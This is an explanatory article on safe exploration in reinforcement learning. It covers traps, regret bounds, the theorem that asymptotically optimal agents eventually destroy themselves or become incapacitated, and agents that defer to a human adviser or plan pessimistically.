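# Safe exploration in learning agents and how social transmission constrains it

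## Learning by trial and error when some mistakes cannot be undone

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by acting while avoiding the harm that the learning itself can cause, or keeping that harm below a stated limit. It arises for any learner that finds out what its actions do by taking them, such as a young rat tasting a new food, a child near a stove, a robot arm, or a computer program that adjusts its behaviour to a score. Computer scientists treat it mostly as part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and error. Biologists and psychologists study much the same problem when they ask how animals and people survive the dangerous early part of life, and they pay more attention to what individuals learn from one another.

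A forager picking mushrooms in an unfamiliar forest illustrates the parts of the problem. Each mushroom presents a situation, which includes its cap, where it grows, and how hungry the forager is. The possible actions are to eat it, leave it, or carry it home. The reward is a number for how good or bad the result is. The forager's policy is the rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. Eating only the yellow ones under the birches is a policy, and so is deciding by coin toss.

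A forager who eats only one familiar kind of mushroom will never find out whether another kind is better. Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn what it does, and not only because it looks best now. Exploring is often worthwhile, since a single disappointing meal can lead to years of better ones. But some mushrooms are deadly, and a forager who dies from eating one cannot use what they learned.

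### Bandits, decision processes, regret and traps

The simplest mathematical version of trial and error is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In every round the learner has the same options, whatever it chose before, and each option gives a reward with a probability the learner does not know.

A Markov decision process extends a simple bandit by letting actions change the learner's state. A poisoned forager, for example, is in a different state from a healthy one and has different options, which a simple bandit cannot represent. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Later rewards often count for less. In that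 case, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Regret is the usual measure of how well a learner does. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected total reward of the best policy for the environment minus the learner's expected total reward. Some regret is unavoidable because a learner starts out ignorant. Theorists ask that regret grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that makes this impossible. Once the learner is in it, regret grows at least in proportion to time, which means the learner can never regain the value it has lost. Liver failure is a trap in this sense, while a night of stomach cramps is only a temporary loss.

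In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call any irreparable error a catastrophe. Their standard example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

### The two-action example

Kosoy's example has two possible worlds and two actions, a and b. In the first world, the learner receives a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it moves to another state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does there. The second world is the same with a and b swapped. The learner cannot tell the two worlds apart before its first choice.

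Suppose a rule runs for 1,000 rounds and starts with a with probability p. In the first world, it starts with b with probability 1 − p and then forfeits all 1,000 points, so its expected regret is at least 1,000 × (1 − p). Likewise, its expected regret in the second world is at least 1,000 × p. These two figures add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more. No rule can avoid this, because the learner must make its first choice before it has any evidence about which world it is in. A learner that tosses a coin once and sticks with the result expects to lose 500 points in either world, while one that always takes a loses nothing in the first world and all 1,000 points in the second. Doubling the number of rounds doubles these losses.

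The learner can tell from the first reward which world it is in, but by then a wrong choice has already trapped it. The difficulty comes entirely from the trap. If the bad action gave a reward of 0 only in the round when the learner took it, the learner could try a, switch if the reward was 0, and lose at most one point in 1,000 rounds.

Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner can neither neglect it nor risk it. The example is at least as old as Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), in which the first move sends the system to heaven or to hell depending on the version of the environment, and no single system does well in both. Hutter contrasts this with a system that only predicts the next symbol in a sequence, for which there is a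 bound on how many more errors it makes than a predictor that knows the true probabilities. No such simple bound carries over to a system that acts, because a wrong action can change everything that comes after it, whereas a wrong prediction leaves the sequence unchanged.

A real forager can leave the mushroom alone. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies learners with this option to abstain. The option matters because it lets the forager go hungry instead of risking ruin. But a forager who always abstains learns nothing and, if the mushrooms were good, misses a meal every day for life. The regret from those missed meals also grows in proportion to time, so abstaining keeps the forager safe without solving the learning problem.

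Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some proofs periodically reset the learner to its starting point, and others require that it can always reach any state from any other. A third approach is to evaluate the learner only by how well it acts from whatever state it has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a learner in a bad state it can never leave counts as a success, since all its actions there are equally good. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments enter every trap they encounter.

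A deeper objection is that whether a situation contains a trap depends on how one describes one's own ignorance. A reply to the 2018 forum post *Musings on Exploration* gives an example in which action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If chance is part of the world, A is the right choice and carries no regret, even for the unlucky 30%. If the outcome was fixed all along and the learner did not know it, the same choice carries enormous regret in the worlds where A leads to hell. Regret can therefore penalize the learner for lacking information it was never given. The reply concludes that one cannot realistically ask for an agent that almost certainly survives all traps, but can ask for one that acts as well as possible given its designers' own beliefs.

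That seems right, and it makes the main difficulty one of having well-founded beliefs. An estimated 70% chance of heaven is useful only if the estimate has some basis, and the learner in the two-action example has had no chance to acquire one. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 forum post about learners that can defer to an adviser, states the general rule that what a learner already knows about the world limits the reward it can guarantee.

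It is debatable how often real dangers offer as few clues as the one in the example. *Musings on Exploration* argues that most of them leave clues elsewhere. For instance, smaller tests in uninhabited places and some modelling are enough to show that firing a whole nuclear arsenal is dangerous. The reply says this is not quite true and gives an unlikely but coherent counterexample from physics, in which the only experiments that could show whether a procedure is safe might cause the disaster. Clues also help only a learner that can interpret them. To infer anything about one white mushroom from another, the forager must already assume that things that look alike act alike, and with mushrooms that assumption can be fatal.

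### Where the missing knowledge can come from

So the learner needs prior knowledge, meaning anything it has before its own trials. The forager's oldest prior knowledge is inherited. For example, people spit out very bitter things without having to learn to. Inherited tendencies work from the first day and require no trials by the individual, but they fit the dangers that ancestors faced, and a deadly mushroom may not taste bad.

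Written rules can be far more specific. In the theory, they appear as a constraint that the learner knows in advance, a list of which actions cause catastrophe in which states. The list is hard to write. Kosoy observes that for any task a person can accomplish, the knowledge already exists, and the challenge is conveying it to the learner. Either somebody turns it into a formal specification by hand, or a human takes part in the learning. Kosoy finds the second option more attractive because human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive.

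A safe starting policy requires less knowledge. A forager whose family has always eaten chanterelles from one slope can keep doing so without knowing what makes other foods unsafe. The policy is probably not the best one, but the learner can depart from it gradually or return to it when in doubt.

Recorded demonstrations, such as a notebook of what earlier foragers gathered and ate, cover more cases, but their omissions are ambiguous. A species may be missing because it is poisonous or because it never grew there. Watching others in person resolves some of this ambiguity, even when the demonstrator doesn't intend to teach, because the observer sees what the demonstrator passes over and sometimes what happens after a bad choice.

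When a learner is unsure about the mushroom in its hand, a live adviser can answer on the spot. How much the adviser must know varies with the method. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) requires only that the adviser know some safe action, not that the adviser recognise every catastrophic one. This is much easier to satisfy, since the learner can nearly always put the mushroom down and go home. Advisers are also expensive, and Plaut's work on abstaining starts from the concern that a capable one may be impractical at scale. The learner must also notice that it is unsure in order to ask.

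Social learning is learning from the behaviour, signals or products of others, and social transmission is the passing of knowledge between individuals through social learning. Learning from a rule in a book, a notebook, a neighbour's basket or a warning is social learning, but having an inherited tendency clearly is not.

Prior beliefs from any of these sources can still mislead a learner. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an idealised learner that starts out believing that any departure from some arbitrary policy probably leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy yields tolerable reward, the learner never departs from it, and so never finds out that the belief is false. A false taboo on an edible mushroom could last for the same reason.

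### Why people mostly survive their own curiosity

People explore all their lives in a world where many mistakes cannot be undone, yet most do not die from exploring. This is partly because the world is regular, so someone who prefers simple hypotheses will usually guess correctly what an untried action does. Regularity cannot be the full explanation, because sometimes the only way to find out is to experiment. People also have evolved instincts that help, such as the expectation that solid objects occupy three-dimensional space and push one another.

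People also avoid irreversible mistakes by learning from others. Parents tell a child that the stove is hot, and an adult can draw on much of what a civilisation has found out. By the time people begin to experiment on their own, others have already ruled out many of the worst options, and most of those that remain are survivable. On this view, social transmission steers people's exploration towards safe options, as an adviser does for an artificial learner.

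One objection is that learning from parents doesn't explain how people first discovered what was dangerous. The parents learned about stoves from someone else, and so did the people who taught them. But humanity as a whole had no parents to learn from, so people had to find out which mushrooms were poisonous by eating them.

For most of history, the world was fairly safe for a group learning by trial and error. A single person could rarely do anything that would ruin everyone, so the group could recover from mistakes that an individual could not. If one forager in a village of a hundred dies from eating a poisonous mushroom, the other ninety-nine can learn to avoid it. The same reasoning applies one level up, to evolution, since it is hard to produce a species that wipes out all life.

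This answer is an empirical claim, since nothing in the logic of learning guarantees that individual errors stay small compared with the group. The claim is weaker in an age when a few people can do damage on a very large scale. On this account, social transmission spares others from repeating a dangerous trial, though someone still makes it once or a few times and suffers the harm. This works only if others can learn of the mistake even when it kills the person who made it, and if the news reaches other foragers before they eat the same kind of mushroom.

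### What "safe" can mean for a learner

Researchers use "safe exploration" to mean at least three different goals, and a method that meets one can fail another badly. The strictest goal is to cause no harm at any step of learning. A looser goal is to limit harm during learning. The third is only that the final policy be safe, regardless of any harm done during learning.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's aim as achieving high reward while satisfying safety constraints both in training and in later use. It distinguishes constraints that must hold at every moment from limits on expected total cost, where cost is a measure of harm recorded separately from reward. A robot arm's limit on turning force must hold at every moment, since exceeding it even once can wreck the hardware.

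If a fatal poisoning in the forest has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected total cost is 0.01, a policy that kills one forager in a hundred meets the limit exactly but fails the strict goal. Limiting the average may be enough for small, recoverable harms, but with a trap, a low average across many foragers does not help the one who dies.

A computer program could poison ten thousand simulated foragers while learning a perfect rule for picking mushrooms and still fully meet the third goal. This does no harm as long as the foragers are simulated. Kosoy worries about tasks such as surgery or steering a spacecraft, where a simulation may not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world and the learner has to finish learning on the real task. Plaut and colleagues raise the same concern about machines that are fully trained before they are deployed. A sufficiently general agent will eventually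 meet situations unlike any it has seen, and it will then be exploring again, even if its training has formally ended.

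## Proofs about agents that explore alone

Suppose an agent has ten actions, one of them fatal, and on 5% of its steps it picks one of the ten at random. On its other steps it takes the action that has worked best so far, which is never the fatal one. Its chance of dying on any one step is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. About half of such agents die by step 138, and only about 0.7% (0.995 to the power 1,000) survive 1,000 steps.

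An obvious fix is to explore less over time. Whether this saves the agent depends on the sum of its exploration probabilities over all future steps. If it explores with probability 1/t² at step t, the sum is about 1.64, so it makes fewer than two random choices on average and survives forever with probability 84%. But two random choices among ten actions teach it very little, and if it has never tried the best action, it will probably never discover it.

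If the agent instead explores with probability 1/t, the sum of the exploration probabilities is infinite. The agent keeps trying every action, at longer and longer intervals, and eventually tries the fatal one. Its probability of survival is 47% after 1,000 steps and 24% after a million, and keeps falling toward zero.

The classic proofs that a learner ends up acting optimally require its exploration probabilities to sum to infinity. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives conditions for learners whose exploration fades. In any state that it keeps visiting, the learner must try every action infinitely often, while its share of random choices shrinks to zero. For example, it can explore with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is a constant below 1. If a state that it keeps visiting offers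 a fatal action, the schedule that lets the learner find the best action there also makes it eventually take the fatal one.

An agent can miss an opportunity forever even if its exploration probabilities sum to infinity over all steps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that some features of an environment may appear only very rarely. If an opportunity comes up only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores at those steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These add up to only 1, so the agent may well never explore when the opportunity is available.

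### Assumptions that make every mistake recoverable

Most proofs about learning agents avoid the problem of the fatal action by assuming resets, assuming the agent can always get back, or using a lenient measure of regret. If the agent lives in episodes of 100 steps, for example, it loses at most the rest of one episode by taking the fatal action, and it can avoid that action in all later ones. People learn video games this way, and resets suit any program that trains in a simulator, but they don't apply to a forager, who has only one episode.

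Where there are no resets, the agent has to find its own way back. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard this is by the environment's diameter, D. This is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. With high probability, their algorithm's regret after T steps is at most about D × S × √(A × T), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound depends on D because a bad exploratory step can put the agent in a poor part of the environment, from which it may need D steps to return. They also proved that in the worst case every algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to √(D × S × A × T). When there is no way back, D is infinite and the upper bound gives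 no guarantee.

Theorists call an environment with a finite diameter "communicating". Jaksch and colleagues reserve "ergodic" for the stricter case in which every policy eventually visits every state. Writers on safe exploration often use "ergodic" for the looser condition that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) write in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that under this condition "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that researchers present it as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after a crash.

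The assumption is still in use. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) names it in its title. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a milder condition that is enough for some results, which is that the agent can get from any state to where the best policy would settle. An environment with a fatal state doesn't meet that condition either, because the agent can't leave the fatal state.

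Even when no state is fatal, not knowing whether a state is reachable can increase a learner's regret. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a family of environments that differ in a parameter ε. When ε is above zero, the best policy earns 1 per step, but the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between two states by the fastest route, is 1/ε. When ε is zero, that trip is impossible and the best policy earns only 1/2 per step. A learner without prior knowledge cannot tell a very small ε from zero, so if it learns efficiently when the trip is possible, its regret must grow faster than logarithmically when the trip is impossible. In the experiments, regret over T steps grew like √T for an algorithm without the relevant prior knowledge and like log T for one that had it. After a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log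 T is about 14.

Jaksch and colleagues compare their learner with the path the optimal policy would have taken. They deliberately avoid the lenient measure of regret, which judges the agent only from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter use a similarly lenient standard in an earlier paper, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), and concede that even an agent that destroys itself on the first step meets it.

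### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one further assumption, even this forgiving standard is incompatible with staying alive.

Their definitions come from Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired precision. It may have infinitely many states, its rules may change, and it never resets. The value of a policy at a given moment is the expected discounted reward from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The optimal value is the highest value any policy could have at that moment, given what has already happened.

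An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's own value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. An agent that pulls the worse arm of a two-armed slot machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better arm at all other steps, meets the weak standard on that machine but fails the strong one. Its pulls of the worse arm become rare enough (ten in the first 1,000 steps) that the average gap shrinks to zero, but the gap itself reopens at each of those pulls.

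The further assumption, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. A value near 1 would mean near-maximal rewards from then on. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often if enough lesser rewards come in between.

The proof depends on the paper's "Try Everything" lemma. For any computable plan of action, any number of steps m, and any recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

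Suppose a forager keeps passing white mushrooms but never eats one. There is a computable world that matches the forager's own except that eating one white mushroom brings maximal reward forever. Because the forager never eats one, it has the same experiences and acts the same way in both worlds. In the second world, its optimal value is 1 whenever a white mushroom is within reach, but its actual value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption, and the gap never closes. The forager therefore fails the standard, which covers every computable world. A forager that eats fifty and then stops also fails, because in another computable world the fifty-first brings maximal reward forever. The proof extends this argument to plans of several steps by induction on their length.

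An event is accessible infinitely often if, from some recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a fixed plan of k steps would cause it with probability at least ε > 0. By the lemma, the agent follows that plan infinitely often. Each attempt multiplies the probability that the event has still not happened by at most 1 − ε, just as each step in the opening example multiplied the agent's chance of survival by 0.995, and the product goes to zero. This proves the theorem that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

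The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. It covers only events that are accessible with a positive long-run frequency, which either happen or stop being accessible that often. A weakly optimal agent could therefore survive if its opportunities to destroy itself became increasingly rare.

The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, and the proof works for any such definition. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent incapacitated. They reason that a person or an autopilot that could not destroy itself would have lost most of its ordinary powers. They note that staff at psychiatric hospitals know even a pen gives a patient the means. They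 concede that "incapacitated" does not suit a chess program, which was never able to destroy itself.

"Incapacitated" is still too broad a term. An agent with no working limbs and an agent whose owners have fenced off every cliff both satisfy the theorem, and the proof does not distinguish between them. Yet the second case is close to what the paper's conclusion recommends when it describes parents who arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can break an arm but not a neck.

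### The agents it covers

Cohen and colleagues name three agents that the result applies to. All are Bayesian, meaning they start with a probability for each possible environment and revise these probabilities as evidence comes in.

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. It therefore takes only actions that would be best in some environment it still considers possible. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold, seeking information regardless of reward. Inq also seeks information, but explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each cell held a permanent trap with probability 0.2, all three explored until they fell into traps.

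The paper calls Thompson sampling weakly asymptotically optimal and cites *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016). That work instead proves optimality "in mean", which allows bad mistakes forever as long as their probability shrinks to zero, and leaves the weak version open. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) also lists Thompson sampling as optimal in mean. Thompson sampling's place on the list therefore depends on a separate statement by Cohen and colleagues that all three agents obey the Try Everything lemma, even where heaven exists.

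Leike and colleagues had already warned that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it hides a reward, and *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of such agents, repeated the warning. The proof adds that even a goal far weaker than low regret is enough to doom the agent. It also leaves theorists with few alternatives, because Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), had found asymptotic optimality to be the only nontrivial objective standard for general environments.

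### What a learner gains by giving up the guarantee

The theorem concerns an infinite future and does not specify when the agent will die. If one action in 1,000 is fatal and the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it is certain to die eventually, but it has a 98.6% chance of surviving its first million steps. That risk might be acceptable for a machine with a service life of ten years.

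No computable policy, and therefore no real program, can fully meet the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter prove this in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* by constructing, for any such policy, an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets no reward there, while the optimal value is always 1. The proof doesn't cover Inq, because Inq is not computable.

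The theorem is still relevant to real machines, because a computable agent can meet the standard over a smaller set of environments. The argument about the white mushrooms requires only that this set include the true world and copies of it in which one more try brings heaven. The argument does not apply to a learner only if the learner can rule out such copies or is willing to do badly in them, and either choice amounts to relying on prior knowledge.

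A Bayesian agent that simply maximises expected reward makes that choice by itself. The best known is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which assigns some prior probability to every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. But if it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that action 1 will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries action 1 again and won't find out if the rewards start at step 200.

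Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behaviour, given what the alternative leads to. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

When one of the authors presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why it did not simply recommend Bayesian agents. The author replied that little can be said in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore, because almost any policy is optimal under some prior. Leike and Hutter had proved a result of this kind, using their prior that makes any departure from a given policy look ruinous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests the usual remedy for such a prior, which is to add an exploration method such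 as Thompson sampling. This restores asymptotic optimality but also brings back the danger of exploring.

Another reader objected that the proof covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, whereas people know that the laws won't change and so can do well without trying everything. The author replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must either risk destruction or give up some knowledge, and perhaps some good policies with it. The objection is sound for physics but weaker for a new drug or an unfamiliar mushroom, where nobody has good reason to be that confident before trying it.

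Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that the theorem does not rule out a useful kind of safe exploration. An agent with a good model of the world can explore where it is unsure of the outcome but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. Shah gave the example of someone who tries new foods, unsure whether they will taste good but confident that they are not poisonous.

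Moldovan and Abbeel had worked out a version of this idea in 2012. Their agent starts with a probability distribution over how its environment might work. It may follow a policy only if it could get home with at least a chosen probability δ when recalled at a random moment. The same way home has to work across the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose one of two roads leads back and the other is fatal, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the safe one. Setting out is then unsafe, even though a safe return exists in either case. Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check efficiently.

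This guarantee holds for an agent exploring alone, but it is only as reliable as the agent's starting beliefs, and δ must be very high for the agent to survive many trips. An agent that makes 100 independent trips, each with a 99% chance of getting home, has a 37% chance of surviving them all.

Another question on LessWrong was how to weaken asymptotic optimality and still have something worth proving. The author did not think there was a good answer, and suggested only the paper's guarantee for Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploring to an adviser.

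## Proofs about agents that can ask an adviser

In the two-action example, a learner working alone has an expected loss of at least 500 of 1,000 points in one of the two worlds. If it can ask someone who knows which action is safe, it can avoid the whole loss with one question. It is harder to determine how good the adviser has to be, how often the learner must ask, and how it can tell that it should ask.

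### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives the learner one extra action, delegating to an adviser who acts in its place. The learner then sees what the adviser did and which state followed. The learner begins with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it, so watching the adviser gives evidence about both.

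The adviser must meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, which means it never enters a trap. It must also have a probability above some fixed ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. Even a poor adviser can meet both conditions. For example, if there are ten actions and none leads to a trap, an adviser that picks among them at random qualifies for any ε below 0.1.

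The algorithm then works as follows.

1. The learner gives all N hypotheses the same probability.
2. At the start of each interval of T rounds, it draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis. This is a form of Thompson sampling.
3. In each round, it takes that policy's action only if, under every surviving hypothesis, the adviser might take the same action in this state. If the adviser never would under even one of them, the learner delegates.
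4. It updates the probabilities in the light of the new state and, if it delegated, of the adviser's choice.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the hypothesis it drew is among them, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that pass the check in step 3, and delegates when there are none.

The check works because the adviser never enters a trap, so the learner can treat anything the adviser might do as safe without needing a list of dangers. In the pseudocode for Kosoy's learner, an action passes if all surviving hypotheses allow it, even if the adviser has not yet taken it in that state. The learner can therefore approve an action on one slope because of what the adviser did on another. Cohen and colleagues describe a stricter rule, in which the learner repeats only what it has already seen the adviser do in the same state.

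Without step 5, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep the learner delegating. Discarding such a hypothesis risks discarding the true one, but Kosoy shows that the probability of this is at most about η × N.

In the two-action example, the learner starts with two hypotheses, each with probability 1/2. The adviser always takes a under the first and b under the second, because the other action is a trap. Suppose the learner draws the first hypothesis, whose best action is a. The adviser would never take a under the second hypothesis, so the learner delegates. The adviser then takes a, which rules out the second hypothesis, and a passes the check in every later round. The learner has delegated once and lost no reward, because the adviser's action also earned the full reward.

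Kosoy's general bounds depend on the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many rounds ahead rewards still matter. Regret grows at most like H^(3/4), and the number of delegations at most like H^(1/4). Leaving out constants, the bounds for a horizon of 10,000 rounds are a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. For 100 million rounds, they are a regret of one million, which is 1% of the attainable total, and 100 delegations. Delegations stay rare because each one is expected to reveal at least a minimum amount of information, and a learner with N hypotheses has only a limited amount to learn.

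However, the regret bound contains a factor of N to the power 1.5, so even ignoring the other factors, it guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds N to the power 6. That is a million rounds for ten hypotheses and 10^18 for a thousand.

A learner that always delegated would not achieve these bounds. If all actions are safe and the adviser chooses at random, always delegating loses a fixed share of the reward forever. Kosoy's learner relies on the adviser to rule out traps and works out for itself which safe action is best.

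### Mentee and the value of information

Kosoy's result covers a finite list of hypotheses about a finite number of states. Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose after their negative theorem, can face any computable environment. It starts with probabilities for the possible environments and for the adviser's possible policies. On most steps it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, and on the others the adviser acts for it.

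How often the adviser acts depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. Suppose Mentee thinks it equally likely that the adviser always eats white mushrooms and that the adviser never does. Watching the adviser come across one then gives Mentee one bit of information. Once Mentee is 99% sure, watching again gives only 0.08 bits on average. For every possible length m, Mentee calculates how much information it would expect to gain if the adviser acted for m steps in a row. The probability of deferring is a weighted sum of these gains, with each term capped. The sum includes long runs because Mentee may learn nothing from watching one step but something from watching ten. It also includes runs that could have started a few steps earlier, so that the adviser has a fair chance of finishing one.

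The first theorem is that the probability of Mentee deferring to the adviser goes to zero. Mentee's starting beliefs contain a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't gain an infinite amount of information, as it would if this probability kept returning above some fixed level. By then, Mentee accurately predicts what would happen if it followed the adviser's policy, and it would detect if its own policy earned less. In the limit it therefore does at least as well as the adviser, even if the adviser is far from optimal.

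This is weaker than it sounds. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward, and it can still enter a fatal state if it generalises badly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the exploration is safe. The comparison with the adviser also starts from whatever state Mentee has reached, so Mentee would pass even if it had already trapped itself.

Mentee was tested in the 10 × 10 grid whose traps caught all three asymptotically optimal agents. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The adviser knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than any of those three agents or its adviser, while deferring to the adviser on about 6.7% of steps. It beat the adviser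 because it could return to a dispenser it knew about. But the adviser kept leading it away, and the probability of deferring fell only slowly.

The simulation was a favourable case because the adviser was built to know every trap, and Mentee knew in advance what kinds of cell the grid contained and what kinds of adviser were possible. Even so, the exact calculation was too large, so the experimenters approximated it by sampling possible futures six steps ahead.

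### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent cautious when it acts on its own as well. The agent selects its models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

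Suppose a forager has three models, with probabilities 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. Eating a white mushroom is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, where it is deadly. Leaving it is worth 0.5 in all three. Eating is worth 0.79 on average, so an ordinary maximiser eats. With β at 0.8, the pessimist considers only the first two models, whose probabilities sum to 0.88, and eats too. With β at 0.95, it also considers the deadly model, so the worst case of eating drops to 0 and it leaves the mushroom alone.

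Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also needs a rule for deferring to the adviser. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the adviser at random from its beliefs, and calculates what following that adviser would earn in that world. It defers if this value exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin. It also defers if that worst-case value is 0, which means that every plan would earn nothing in some plausible world. As with Mentee, the probability of deferring goes to zero and the agent's value comes to match or exceed the adviser's.

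The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Its proof reverses the argument that asymptotically optimal agents are doomed, in which the agent could not rule out a copy of the true world where one more try brings heaven. Cohen and Hutter instead consider a copy in which the new event brings a reward of zero forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can make this copy less probable relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the set of plausible models, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent must then choose something else or defer.

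So a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to be the first to cause such an event. Nobody has to define or foresee the event. The proof requires only that a computer could recognise it within the same limits on time and memory that the agent allows for its world models.

The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the copy in which the event is ruinous. If w is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. A lower β can be enough if the adviser first takes every action for a long period, because by the end of it the agent assigns more probability to the true world and its copies.

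In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it begins to act. He adds that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism, since it might defer to the adviser forever. A later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, explains why. If every action has some plausible account of how it ends badly, the agent cannot act. More experience with the adviser helps because it leaves fewer plausible accounts in which ordinary actions are fatal.

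The guarantee also covers only who takes the last step before an event. In an example from the paper, the adviser chooses heads or tails with a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to favour heads. If the adviser made every choice, an onlooker would probably never become 99% certain that the coin is biased, but with the agent choosing most of the time, this is certain to happen eventually. The theorem makes it likely that the adviser makes the decisive choice, but the agent's earlier choices brought the onlooker close to that level of certainty. Here the change is harmless and even welcome. If the agent's fishing had brought a fishery close to collapse, it would not matter much that the adviser probably made the final catch.

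### Golden Handcuffs, a simpler pessimist

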